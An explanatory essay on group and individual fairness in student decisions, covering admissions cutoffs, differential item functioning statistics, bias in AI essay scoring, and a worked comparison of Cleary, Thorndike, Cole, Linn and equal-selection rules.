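# Group and individual fairness in high-stakes decisions about students

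## What the two kinds of fairness ask of a decision about a student

Group fairness and individual fairness are two standards for judging the decisions that schools, universities and exam bodies make about students. Group fairness requires some statistic of the decisions, or of the mistakes in them, to be equal across groups such as races, sexes or income bands. Individual fairness requires that students who are similar for the purpose of the decision receive similar treatment. Most admissions offices would say they want both, but often they can't fully achieve both.

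Suppose a university ranks 300 applicants by an entrance mark out of 100. The 100 applicants from schools in poor districts need a 69 to get in, and everyone else needs a 72. The university admits 15 of the 100 applicants from poor districts (15%) and 60 of the other 200 (30%). A headteacher from one of the poor districts complains about the gap in admission rates. A refused applicant from a richer district, who got a 70, complains that a friend from a poor district got in with the same mark.

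The headteacher and the applicant both have their facts right. The headteacher's complaint concerns group fairness and can't be checked from any single student's file, while the applicant's concerns individual fairness and can be checked by comparing two files. If the university widens the allowance, the admission rates move closer together, but more pairs of applicants with equal marks get different decisions. If it drops the allowance, those pairs disappear and the gap in rates grows. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe more generally how one threshold for everybody treats similar people alike but accepts groups at different rates, while separate thresholds can equalise the rates but treat similar people differently.

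The university can also reply to the refused applicant that the two students weren't alike to begin with. A 70 from a school with few resources might be evidence of more ability than a 70 from a school with plenty. Whether that reply is sound depends on facts about marks and schools, and partly on what the university thinks its places are for.

### The basic terms

A score is the number that a test or model gives a student and that a decision is based on. The target is the outcome the score should predict or measure. Kizilcec and Lee (2020) give an admissions example in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*. A college picks a measure of past students' success, such as their final grade average or whether they finished the degree. It then fits a model that predicts this measure from the school grades, test results, activities and essay features in their applications. The measure of success is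 the target, and the model's prediction for a new applicant is the score.

The cutoff is the score above which the institution selects or flags a student. In Kizilcec and Lee's example, officers might read further only in the files of applicants whose predicted success lies above some threshold. Applicants may have no idea where such a line falls. Many top-ranked US colleges do not share their minimum academic requirements, according to McLean (2026), in *Should elite colleges share academic cutoffs for admissions?*

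A group's base rate is the share of its members who reach the target. For applicants, this is the share who would succeed if the university admitted them all. A group's selection rate is the share that the institution selects or flags. The headteacher quoted selection rates of 15% and 30% but no base rates. The gap is hard to defend if the two groups would pass the first year equally often. A difference in base rates would give the university some defence, though people could still ask why the rates differ and whether passing the first year was the right target.

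A decision can be wrong in two ways. A wrong yes, or false positive, selects or flags a student who does not reach the target. A wrong no, or false negative, passes over a student who does reach it, or would have if given the chance. In warning systems, the target is usually something bad, such as dropping out, so a wrong yes flags a student who would have stayed.

Different versions of group fairness compare groups' selection rates, false positive rates, false negative rates, or the success rates of students with the same score. An auditor needs only the decisions, each student's group and, for most versions, the eventual outcomes. Individual fairness also requires a rule for which students count as similar, which is much harder to agree on. Benítez-Peña and colleagues say this is why individual fairness has been less common in applied work. Common education statistics, such as enrolment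 rates, graduation rates and achievement gaps, are also used to compare groups.

However, group comparisons can miss much of what makes a decision unfair. Kizilcec and Lee imagine a college that admits applicants by random number generator. On average, it would admit the same share of every group, so comparing selection rates would show no difference, and they accept that the method is free of bias and discrimination. They still call it unfair because the process is arbitrary and nobody can account for its results. Two applicants with identical files could get opposite decisions, and the college could give neither of them a reason.

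### An example: 500 applicants for 100 places

A university has 100 places and 500 applicants. Of the applicants, 100 belong to a minority group and 400 to the majority. All of them have taken the same test, and the university must use their scores to predict who would pass the first year. It could set a single cutoff for everyone or a separate cutoff for each group. To work out the effects of either choice, it needs to know how the scores are spread within each group and how likely students with a given score are to pass.

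The two kinds of error are linked because the number of places is fixed. When a student takes a place and then fails, a refused applicant who might have passed went without it. *Bias in Selection*, Cole's research report for the American College Testing Program, addresses problems of this kind. Cole reviewed several existing definitions of bias and proposed a new model based on equal opportunity for the applicants who would succeed.

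### Which decisions, and what an error costs

Admission is only one of the decisions where scores carry this much weight. The costs below are those that fall on the student.

| Decision | What a "yes" is | A wrong yes | A wrong no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | An offer of a place | Time and fees spent on a degree the student doesn't finish | Loss of a degree the student would have earned |
| Exam grade | A grade high enough for the next step | Entry to a course or job the student isn't ready for | A lost place or job, although the student knew the material |
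| Placement | A seat in the more advanced class | Struggling or failing in a class pitched too high | Months on material already learned, and sometimes no route to later courses |
| Graduation | The diploma | A qualification without the skills behind it, which later employers may discover | Extra time and fees, or no diploma, for a student who met the standard |
| Early-warning flag | A flag as likely to fail or leave | Unneeded meetings, perhaps lower expectations from teachers | No help until it is late |
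| Misconduct accusation | A charge of cheating | An investigation and possibly a penalty for honest work | Little for the student who cheated; classmates bear the cost |

Many US students who are admitted to college don't finish. Of those who enrolled in 2019, 61.1% had completed within six years, according to the House Committee on Education and Workforce Democrats' *Unlocking Student Success* (2026), and roughly 37.6 million working adults had some college and no degree at the start of the 2023–24 school year. Admitting them was not always a mistake, because many leave over money or other trouble outside the classroom, which no admissions test could foresee. As for applicants who are wrongly refused, the same report cites studies in which graduates earn significantly more over a lifetime than people who stopped at high school. Some of that difference presumably reflects who goes to college,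 so it overstates what these applicants lose.

The two errors also differ in how easy they are to find. A university has a record of a student who enrols and fails, but not of how a refused applicant would have done there. A university that studies only its own students will therefore learn a lot about its mistaken admissions but very little about its mistaken refusals. As Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, says in NYU's *Should colleges use AI in admissions?*, "We don't know how somebody would have done who you didn't admit." Stoyanovich advises colleges to avoid tools that claim to predict social outcomes, since nobody can check whether they work. Exam grades are easier to check because a second examiner can re-mark the same script and find errors in both directions.

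The fairness of early-warning flags is hard to judge because their effect depends on how the college responds. If it offers tutoring, a flag is a benefit, and a group with few flags may be missing out. If it steers the student towards an easier subject, the same flag is a burden. Chinta, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FairAIED*, a survey of AI in education, warn that tools trained on historical data might flag minority students as at risk too often, because past results reflect poverty as well as ability. Tutoring also makes it harder to check whether a flag was accurate. When a flagged student gets tutoring and passes, the flag looks like a mistake, although the tutoring it prompted may be why the student passed.

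In misconduct cases, nearly all the harm to students comes from false accusations. Software that tries to detect AI-written text sometimes flags honest writing, and IEEE Spectrum's *College Admissions* reports that its use has left US schools open to accusations of bias against non-native English speakers. An honest student who is charged has a grievance as an individual, whatever happens to anyone else. If such charges fall mostly on non-native speakers, they also have a grievance as a group.

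### How colleges now use AI on applications

Colleges have more applications to read than they used to. The Common Application, which students use to apply to many US colleges at once, handled 9.4 million first-year applications in the 2025–26 season, 5% more than the year before. Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (January 2026) described admissions departments across the country turning to AI to read essays and review transcripts.

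Virginia Tech has been unusually open about how its system works. It received 57,622 applications for 7,000 places in one year, and each applicant writes four short essays. Two people used to score every essay. Gecker (2025) reported in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* that since autumn 2025 one of the two readers has been an AI model, which learned from past essays and the scoring rubric. A second person reads an essay only if the model and the human reader differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale; otherwise, only one person reads it. The university says the model only confirms human scores, and expects to save at least 8,000 hours of reading.

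Other colleges use the technology differently. The California Institute of Technology has an AI chatbot interview applicants on video about the research projects they submit, and faculty then review the recording. Georgia Tech began with clerical work, using AI to enter transfer students' transcripts. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill drew heavy criticism after its student newspaper reported that AI was rating the grammar and style of applicants' essays; the university says that trained people evaluate every application. Entering transcripts and rating essays are both "using AI in admissions", but rating essays produces a score in the full sense and raises most of the questions about fairness.

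Colleges usually give the assurance that a human makes the decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of that assurance, using an experiment inside the 2021–22 admissions cycle of a highly selective US university. The researchers built two models with similar overall accuracy from slightly different historical data. Each model estimated an applicant's chance of admission, which officers saw as a number from 1 to 10 beside the file. For each of 19,545 applications, the officer saw the number from one model, chosen at random. The models disagreed about more than 70% of the applicants. This is troubling for individual fairness, because the same student could look stronger or weaker depending on an arbitrary choice of training data. Yet showing officers the more favourable number did not meaningfully raise an applicant's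 chance of admission on average.

This is good evidence that officers at that university used their own judgement, but it may not apply to other colleges. The university applied no cutoff at any stage, and officers treated the number as a rough signal for deciding which files to read early or look at again. A college that discards every file below some score would give its officers no chance to disagree. Lee and colleagues also say that their result doesn't show whether the models themselves are fair.

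Nobody seems to know how many colleges use each approach. Lee and colleagues cite industry surveys finding that about half of admissions offices used some kind of AI tool by 2023. In September 2026 the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, how widespread the practice is and how colleges check that the results are accurate and impartial. The committee noted reports that some schools use AI for final decisions or are considering it. The request suggests that people outside the colleges can see little of how they use AI.

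Existing oversight is largely advisory. The National Association for College Admission Counseling added a section on AI to its ethics guide in 2025. Student Defense (2026), an advocacy group, recommends that a human be accountable for every admissions decision and that colleges disclose their use of AI before students apply. The group's later report concluded that protections for students have not kept pace with the technology (Sanchez, 2026, *Student Protections Haven’t Kept Up With Higher Ed’s Adoption of AI*). A November article by Carapezza (2026) makes the same criticism in its title, *With little oversight, colleges are using AI to handle admissions work*. Federal investigators do collect admissions data from dozens of universities in discrimination inquiries, and The Harvard Crimson's *Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use* (2026) reports that the Justice Department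 may use AI to analyse the data.

### Where the distinction comes from

The argument between the two standards is much older than this software. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination by race, colour or national origin in institutions that receive federal funds, including universities, and a separate part of the Act covered employers. People immediately began asking whether the tests used by colleges and employers broke the law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the research that followed. In 1966 Robert Guion, who studied employment testing, proposed a standard for individuals. He defined unfair discrimination as occurring when people with equal chances of succeeding in a job have unequal chances of getting it. A few years later Robert Thorndike compared a definition based on each person's predicted result with one based on how results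 are distributed in two groups, and concluded that the two "will always be in conflict".

By March 1976 the subject filled an entire issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement*. The search for a numerical definition then largely stopped. Several of the researchers had come to think that each formula reflected a set of values, and that statistics could not determine whose values to adopt. In 2001, Cole judged that the field had found no agreed way to tell whether a test is fair.

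Computer scientists took up the question again from about 2011, and Hutchinson and Mitchell show that some of their criteria are mathematically identical to those of the 1970s. The usual modern definition of individual fairness dates from 2012, when Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. This is looser than Guion's version, which defined two people as alike if they had an equal chance of success. Under the 2012 definition, a college could call two applicants alike because they have the same marks, or because they have made equal progress from where they started. Kizilcec and Lee point out that which characteristics a college chooses, and how it combines them, can distort the judgement of who has been treated fairly.

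## Settling what the score should measure, and whether it does

Suppose the university with 500 applicants uses a test on which minority applicants score a few points too low for reasons unrelated to ability. An auditor who checks individual fairness by pairing students with equal scores will pair minority students with less able majority students, and will approve when both get the same decision. A faulty target distorts group comparisons in a similar way. Equal opportunity requires that students who would succeed have the same chance of selection in every group. If lecturers mark minority students too harshly, some who mastered the course count as failures, and the auditor's comparison leaves out applicants like them. Both audits can find no unfairness, so it makes sense to examine the score and the target before computing anything from them.

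### What a college wants to judge and what it can see

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish three spaces that are easy to confuse. The construct space, which nobody can observe, contains the qualities a college would like to judge, such as diligence or potential, and the true distances between applicants on those qualities. The observed space contains the data that stand in for those qualities, such as school grades, test results or a questionnaire about grit. The decision space contains the outcomes, which can be a yes or no, or a predicted performance to which the college later applies a cutoff.

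They call a decision rule fair if applicants who are close in the construct space get decisions that are close too. More exactly, given two small distances ε and ε′, any two applicants whose true qualities differ by at most ε must get decisions that differ by at most ε′. This is individual fairness, with similarity based on students' true qualities rather than on what is in their files. The matching standard for groups, non-discrimination, is that the process leading from true qualities to decisions should not distort distances between groups much more than distances within them.

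Nobody can check either standard directly, because both refer to qualities that can't be observed. A college has to assume how its data relate to those qualities, and Friedler and colleagues describe two common assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that distances between applicants in the data are nearly the true distances. "We're all equal" means that the groups have nearly the same spread of true qualities, so any sizeable gap between them in the data is a distortion.

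Suppose one group averages six points less than another on an entrance test. If the scores are accurate, the gap is real and two applicants with a 70 are equally strong, so a lower cutoff for one group would turn away stronger applicants in favour of weaker ones. If the groups are really equal, the test, or something that happened before it, has lowered one group's scores by six points on average. A 70 from that group is then equivalent to roughly a 76 from the other, and using the same cutoff for both would turn away stronger applicants.

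Friedler and colleagues prove that the right method for making fair decisions depends on what we assume about the data. If the data accurately reflect the qualities the score is meant to measure, giving similar decisions to students with similar data guarantees fairness, and forcing equal outcomes across groups is unfair. If the data distort those qualities, and the groups are actually equal in them, equalising outcomes across groups guarantees non-discrimination, while treating students with equal scores equally carries the distortion into the decisions.

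The guarantee for groups does not extend to individuals. The six points may be an average over some students who lost twelve and others who lost none. Adding six to everyone's score leaves the first students six points short and gives the others six points they never lost. Some cases also remain hard even with faithful data. Another of their proofs shows that any yes-or-no rule that admits some applicants and refuses others will separate some who are nearly identical.

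The second assumption can also be a moral position. A college may accept that groups of applicants differ at 18 but hold that it should treat them as equal, because the differences come from things like neighbourhood schools that no applicant chose. How it should use a test then depends on when in a student's life it wants to measure ability. Two colleges could agree on every fact about the same test and applicants and still use the scores differently. A college that wants the students who are best prepared at admission has reason to take an accurate test at face value, while one that wants those with the most potential at birth has reason to discount it.

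I expect many gaps to be partly real and partly distortion, in which case neither assumption holds. Friedler and colleagues allow that bias in the data can widen a true difference.

### Faults in the target

Checking scores against later results should help show how much of a gap is real. But the later results have faults of their own, three of which are common in education.

First, researchers usually check an admissions test by how well it predicts college grades, and those grades may be biased. In the 1960s T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if its predictions for a group ran consistently too high or too low. She compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little sign of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they went on to get, which at face value means the test was biased in their favor. Hutchinson and Mitchell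 point out that the SAT may instead be biased against them, but less so than the grades.

Suppose, for example, that a test lowers a group's scores by three points, and lecturers then take five points off the same group's marks, on the same scale. Predictions from the test will overestimate that group's marks by two points, so the test will seem to favour these students even though it lowered their scores. If the test had also taken off five points, it would have looked perfectly fair. Robert Thorndike warned in the 1970s that people discussing fairness had assumed the target to be "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure".

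A model trained on biased marks will tend to reproduce the bias. Chinta and colleagues warn that essay-grading systems can pick up the preferences of the people whose marks they learned from. Virginia Tech uses a second human reader when the model and the first reader disagree, so this safeguard would miss a bias they share. A college can have other examiners re-mark a sample of work with the names removed, but they could still be prejudiced against a student's dialect, which remains visible in the writing.

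Missing outcomes cause a different problem. Suppose 100 applicants score 60 on the test. Thirty of them interview well, and 80% of those would pass the first year. The other 70 interview badly, and 40% of those would pass. The university admits only the 30 and sees 24 of them pass. Its records show an 80% pass rate for students who scored 60, but only 52% of all 100 applicants would have passed. If the university trains a model on these records and stops interviewing, the model will overestimate the pass rate of applicants who score 60.

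This can also create false differences between groups. If interviewers demanded more of one group, its admitted students will pass more often than other students with the same score. A model that uses group membership will then raise its predictions for the whole group because of the strengths of the few who got in. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't fix this. The university could admit a few applicants at random from below the cutoff and follow their progress, but some of them would probably fail and be harmed by it. It could also find out how refused applicants did elsewhere, though other universities teach and mark differently.

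Finally, the target may be convenient but not what the college cares about. First-year results are available within a year, while degree results take several years and what graduates go on to do takes longer still to observe. Students whose schools taught no advanced mathematics may struggle in the first year of an engineering course and catch up by the third. A model trained on first-year results would mark them down for a gap that the degree would close. The models in the admissions experiment described earlier predicted whether officers would admit an applicant, which is an even more convenient target. Such a model can predict officers' decisions very accurately without providing any direct evidence about who does well at university.

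A college with enough records can test how much it matters which outcome its score predicts. It can rank the same applicants by their predicted chance of passing the first year, then by their predicted chance of graduating, and see whose rank changes. If one group as a whole ranks higher on the second list, the choice of outcome partly determines who is admitted.

### Testing single questions for bias

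Analysts can examine the test itself one question at a time. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is harder for students in one group than for equally able students in another. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) explains how Educational Testing Service (ETS), the US organisation behind the TOEFL English test, looks for DIF. Analysts call the group they are worried about the focal group, and the group they compare it with the reference group. They match students from the two groups on total score, then compare how the matched students did on a single question.

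Take 100 students from each group, all with the same total score:

| Group | Correct | Wrong | Odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80 | 20 | 80 ÷ 20 = 4 |
| Focal | 60 | 40 | 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 |

The odds ratio is 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean the question was equally hard for both groups.

A real test has many score levels, and the Mantel-Haenszel method combines their odds ratios into one. At each level, let A and B be the numbers of reference students who got the question right and wrong, C and D the same numbers for focal students, and N the total number of students. The combined odds ratio is the sum of A × D ÷ N over all levels, divided by the sum of B × C ÷ N over all levels. For the single level above, this is 16 ÷ 6, or about 2.7, as before.

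ETS converts the ratio to its delta scale by taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by −2.35. The resulting scale is symmetric around zero, and negative values mean the question is harder for the focal group. Category A contains questions with a delta smaller than 1 in size or not significantly different from zero. Category C contains those with a delta at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1, and category B contains the rest. The example has a delta of about −2.3, which puts it in C, although with only 200 students it just passes a one-sided significance test at the 5% level and would fail a two-sided one.

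Test assemblers at ETS may use a category C question only if the test plan requires it and they judge that the difference isn't due to bias. They must document the reason, and a reviewer must agree. If a question turns out to be in category C after students have sat the test, reviewers look at it before scores go out and remove it from the scoring if it may be unfair.

Matching students on total score greatly changes which questions look suspicious. In *Differential Item Functioning*, Briggs analyzes a 31-question mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On question 8, 55% of the males and 47% of the females answered correctly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after matching. On question 20, 28% of the males and 16% of the females answered correctly, and much of that gap remained after matching, with a delta of −1.45. Twenty-eight questions fell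 into category A and three into B, of which two were harder for the females and one for the males.

A question flagged for DIF is not necessarily biased. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than equally knowledgeable men do. It would be fair in a licensing exam for nurses, who all ought to know the answer, but might be unfair in a test of general knowledge. Matching students by total score can also mislead when a test covers several skills. If most of the questions are on algebra, students with equal totals are roughly equal at algebra, and the few geometry questions may show DIF just because the groups differ in geometry. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) supports this. It used language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 questions written for US state tests, and many of the words associated with DIF came from minor topics that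 the test plans included on purpose.

The statistics also produce both false positives and false negatives. ACT's *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when only about 5% of questions are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags could be due to chance. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for category C often misses DIF even in large samples.

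Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis compares groups, but only among students the analyst treats as similar, so it combines group and individual fairness. Its main weakness is that the analyst judges similarity by total score, which comes from the same test being checked for bias.

If every question in a test is biased against a group, Briggs says, no comparison within the test can reveal it. For example, a mathematics test might use needlessly difficult English in all 50 questions, lowering the scores of students still learning the language by ten marks. A DIF analysis would then match a language learner who scored 30 with a fluent student who also scored 30 but knows less mathematics. The two would do about equally well on each question, so no question would show DIF, and the ten lost marks would look like a real difference in mathematics.

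Zieky replies that ETS runs a preliminary analysis, removes the questions with high DIF from the total, and matches students again on the rest. Zieky also says that ETS relies on outside evidence that the scores support the conclusions people draw from them. Zwick found that removing flagged questions improves detection when most of the DIF runs against one group, but can make it worse when the DIF is balanced. Removing questions can't help in the example above, where there are none to flag. Outside evidence could help, but if it consists of later grades, it brings back the problem of biased grades. DIF testing is therefore a good way to find a few bad questions in a mostly sound test, but it does little to settle whether a gap in total scores is real.

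### Tests that AI writes or scores

In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues (2025) had an OpenAI model write questions for TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. They mixed these with original TIMSS questions and gave them to 1,201 Polish fourth-graders in autumn 2024. The AI-written questions were worse in several ways, and many were too easy or too hard, but they showed no more differential item functioning (DIF) between boys and girls than the originals. Four of about 190 questions showed DIF, two from each source. Three of the four favoured boys, all of them about electrical conductivity.

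However, the model repeatedly wrote questions on the same topics, including electrical conductance. A test with five questions on conductance could favour boys overall even if individual AI-written questions are no worse than human-written ones. The study also excluded children who were not native speakers, whom the model's occasionally awkward Polish might have affected most.

Most of the recent evidence on AI scoring concerns language. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) studied the scoring of science answers by English learners in California. High-scoring answers by these students are scarce in the training data, so models learn what a good answer looks like mostly from fluent writers. They then tend to score English learners too low, even when their knowledge of science is comparable, which can enlarge a disparity already in the data. Adding AI-generated examples to the training data reduced the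 bias against high-scoring English learners about as well as adding real answers did, without lowering overall accuracy.

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, had a model mark 12,100 TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 languages. Human raters had already sorted the essays into low, medium and high bands. Within each band, the model gave speakers of European languages 0.2 to 0.3 points more, on a five-point scale, than speakers of East Asian languages. Among the essays that humans had rated high, the model also rated 86% of German speakers' essays high, but only 52% of Japanese speakers'. The make-up of the training data didn't explain the pattern, because Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost equal numbers of the training essays, yet the model marked Korean speakers down and Spanish speakers up.

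This follows the logic of DIF, using the human band to match essays on quality, but three bands match them only coarsely. Gayed accepts that European-language writers may have been nearer the top of each band, in which case the model was partly detecting real differences in quality. The figures give that explanation some support, because the languages the model scored higher within bands are nearly the same ones, in nearly the same order, as those with the most essays in the high band overall. One would expect this if the stronger groups were also stronger within each band. Bias is still possible, since the human raters could have had the same bias as the model. Finer human scores would help separate the two explanations, but the public data contain only the bands.

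Unlike some other studies, *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found no overall bias by gender, language or task when it tested AI scoring of French exams. It did find small biases by language and task among essays on which the human raters agreed only weakly. The human marks for those essays are unreliable, so it is hard to tell whether the biases come from the model or the raters.

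## Choosing a group criterion: an admissions example with numbers

Suppose the university has checked its test and first-year grades and found both sound. It must now pick 100 of its 500 applicants, and the group criteria select different applicants. This is Case B, one of several examples Cole worked through. Cole included it because studies of US college admissions had often found its pattern. The same test score predicts roughly the same grades in both groups, but the minority group has lower average scores and grades.

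### The applicants and five ways to choose among them

Scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of each group score within one point of the group's average. The average is 0 for the majority and −1 for the minority. One regression line, the line that best predicts first-year results from scores, fits both groups. Half of the majority applicants and 31% of the minority applicants would pass the first year. That makes about 231 applicants who would pass, 200 from the majority and 31 from the minority, for 100 places.

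Cole's figures imply a correlation of 0.5 between test scores and first-year results, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. An applicant's chance of passing is 28% with a score of −1, 50% with a score of 0, and 72% with a score of 1. These chances are the same in both groups, so the score is calibrated.

Each pair of figures in the table gives the minority first and the majority second. The cutoffs and selection rates are Cole's, except those for Linn's rule, which Cole did not consider. Those figures and the last two columns follow from the same assumptions.

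| Rule | Cutoffs | Selection rates | Chance of a place for applicants who would pass | Admitted students who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pass rates among admitted students (Linn) | 0.88 / 0.70 | 3.0% / 24.2% | 7% / 37% | 76% / 76% |
| One cutoff for everyone (Cleary) | 0.71 / 0.71 | 4.5% / 23.9% | 10% / 37% | 74% / 76% |
| Places in proportion to base rates (Thorndike) | 0.11 / 0.78 | 13.3% / 21.6% | 27% / 34% | 63% / 77% |
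| Equal opportunity (Cole) | −0.02 / 0.81 | 16.4% / 20.9% | 32% / 32% | 61% / 78% |
| Equal selection rates | −0.16 / 0.84 | 20% / 20% | 38% / 31% | 59% / 78% |

Across the five rules, the number of minority students admitted ranges from 3 to 20, but the number of the 100 admitted students who would pass ranges only from 74 to 76. The number of passes changes little because the rules only swap applicants who are fairly near the cutoffs. Switching from one cutoff to equal selection rates moves about 16 places from majority applicants with a 66–69% chance of passing to minority applicants with a 46–66% chance, which reduces the number of passes by about two. The choice of rule therefore matters a great deal to the applicants but little to the university, at least if it counts only passes.

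### One cutoff for everyone

The case for a single cutoff starts from the definition of bias in Cleary's *Test Bias* (1966). Written as a formula, an unbiased test has

average of (actual result − predicted result) = 0, in every group.

Case B meets this condition with one shared regression line, so the university can rank all 500 applicants by predicted result and take the top 100. Real groups don't always share a line. At one of Cleary's three colleges, the test predicted higher grades for black students than they earned.

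Calibration is the modern criterion closest to Cleary's condition, but it concerns the chance of passing at a given score rather than the average result that the score predicts. Case B satisfies both. Einhorn and Bass (1971) reached the same cutoffs by starting from Guion's definition, which concerns people with equal chances of success. They turned it into a rule that the last person admitted from each group should have the same chance of succeeding. In Case B that chance is 66%.

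A single cutoff treats applicants with the same score alike, and no other rule has a higher expected number of passes. It mainly benefits the institution, as Cole says, but it also benefits high scorers in either group. It works badly for minority applicants who would pass, since they have a 10% chance of a place, compared with 37% for their majority counterparts.

An unbiased test does this because it picks up only part of what makes students succeed. Among applicants who would pass, the average score is −0.43 for the minority group and 0.40 for the majority group. Many of these minority applicants would do well because of things the test didn't measure, and a cutoff of 0.71 excludes most of them. *Test fairness* (Camilli, 2006) describes this as a general problem with imperfect tests, which treat individuals alike whatever their group, even though the lower-scoring group bears more of the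 mistaken refusals.

The groups in Case B differ by one standard deviation in scores but only half a standard deviation in results. Camilli cites a review of employment tests that found an even larger mismatch. Black and white candidates typically differed by one standard deviation on tests of cognitive ability, but only by about a third of a standard deviation in job performance. Camilli also cites research on US law schools, where between 72% and 88% of the minority students whom a policy based only on numbers would have refused passed the bar exam. Such a policy would have excluded many future lawyers, but the schools had admitted these students partly on other evidence, and refused applicants with the same numbers might have done less well.

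Cole's main objection to the regression rule concerns groups whose success the test predicts poorly. For example, suppose two groups have the same spread of scores, and half the applicants in each would pass. Test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with results in the well-predicted group, but only 0.2 in the poorly predicted group. In the well-predicted group, an applicant who scores one point above average has a predicted result half a point above average. An applicant from the poorly predicted group needs a score 2.5 points above average for the same prediction, because each extra point raises the predicted result by only 0.2. If the university admits everyone with a predicted result at least that high, it takes 16% of the well-predicted group and 0.6% of the poorly predicted one, although half of each group would pass.

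The same thing happens if the university demands a minimum chance of passing. When predictions are less certain, an applicant needs a higher predicted result to have a 66% chance of passing. In another of Cole's cases, the minority group has lower averages and the test predicts its results less well. There, the university admits no minority applicants under either the regression rule or Einhorn and Bass's rule, even though 15.9% of them would pass.

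Cole thinks applicants shouldn't suffer because the university has failed to find a good predictor. Under Cole's rule, the university must admit more of a group if its test works badly for that group, which also gives the university a reason to look for a better test. The drawback is that more of the admitted students fail. In the two cases where prediction was worst for the minority, the expected pass rate among all admitted students fell from 88% to 81% and from 81% to 75%. Cole considers this a modest loss, which may be true at a cheap public college but is less so if the students who fail leave with large debts.

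### A separate cutoff for each group

Robert Thorndike (1971) proposed giving each group places in proportion to the share of its members who would succeed:

Pr(selected) ÷ Pr(would pass) is the same in every group.

In Case B the ratio is 13.3 ÷ 30.9 for the minority and 21.6 ÷ 50 for the majority, or 0.43 for both. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, this rule has no common modern name. It stops a university from filling its places from whichever group's results are easiest to predict, and it favours applicants over the institution. However, the ratio counts everyone selected, whether or not they would pass, so a university could satisfy it by choosing enough of a group's weakest applicants.

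Thorndike's rule also depends heavily on where the university sets the pass mark. If the university in Case B lowered it until 84% of the majority would pass, 69% of the minority would pass. The minority would be due 17 places rather than 13, although nothing about the applicants had changed. *A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* proves more generally that, under the usual assumptions about how scores and results are distributed, a suitable choice of pass mark can make any disparity in selection consistent with the rule. A university that can choose its pass mark after seeing who got in can therefore always claim to comply.

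Cole's rule, published in 1973, looks only at the applicants who would succeed:

Pr(selected | would pass) is the same in every group,

where the vertical bar means "given that". This is the criterion now called equal opportunity, which computer scientists proposed again in 2016. In Case B, an applicant who would pass has a 32% chance of a place in either group. Cole argued that fairness to these applicants should often come before the institution's interest in its pass rate, particularly at public universities. The rule still gives the university and the applicants a shared interest in a better test, since a better test would raise the 32%.

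The guarantee applies collectively to the applicants who would pass. A minority applicant who would pass but scores −0.5 has no chance of a place, while one who scores 0.5 is certain of one. The name can therefore be confusing. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, uses equality of opportunity in its narrow sense for a requirement it also calls individual fairness, which makes no comparison between groups. Cole's rule is a group criterion, and it gives different decisions to minority and majority applicants with the same score if that score is between −0.02 and 0.81.

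Cole's rule also treats a bare pass and a brilliant degree as equally good outcomes. Cole accepts this as a limitation but thinks it reasonable where the institution rewards everyone who reaches a minimum standard, as a university does when it awards degrees.

Equal selection rates, or demographic parity, is the simplest rule:

Pr(selected) is the same in every group.

This rule doesn't require a pass mark or any data on results, which helps if a university distrusts its own marks. It benefits the group with the lower scores, including members who would fail. In Case B, 38% of minority applicants who would pass get a place, compared with 31% of majority applicants who would pass. Richard Darlington briefly mentioned a version of the rule in 1971, that scores should have no correlation with group. The United States Employment Service later used something close to it. Hutchinson and Mitchell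 report that from 1981 the service ranked test takers by percentile within their own ethnic group. Congress banned the practice in 1991.

Darlington preferred to make the value judgement openly. The university first chooses a number k to express how much it wants to admit minority students. It then treats a minority student's result of Y as equal in value to a majority student's result of Y + k. This means admitting the applicants with the highest predicted Y − kC, where C is 0 for minority applicants and 1 for majority applicants.

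In Case B, a k of 0 gives the single cutoff and a k of 0.5 gives equal selection rates. Thorndike's cutoffs correspond to a k of about 0.34 and Cole's to about 0.42, so the four rules can be compared by the size of their allowances. But the right k depends on the situation. In Cole's Case A, the two groups would pass equally often, but minority applicants' test scores are a full point too low. If the university adds a k of 0.5 to the correction for the test, it admits 46% of the minority and 13.6% of the majority.

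### Comparing the students who were admitted

Robert Linn (1973) described a criterion based on the students the university admits:

Pr(would pass | selected) is the same in every group.

Linn introduced this criterion, which computer scientists now call predictive parity, without advocating it. A chapter by Liu and Dorans in Dorans and Cook's *Fairness in Educational Assessment and Measurement* (2016) sorts applicants into four categories: admitted and succeeded, admitted and failed, refused but would have succeeded, and refused and would have failed. A university can observe outcomes only for the students it admitted. Thorndike's and Cole's rules both require the number who were refused but would have succeeded, so Linn's has the practical advantage of being the only one of the three that a university can check from its own records.

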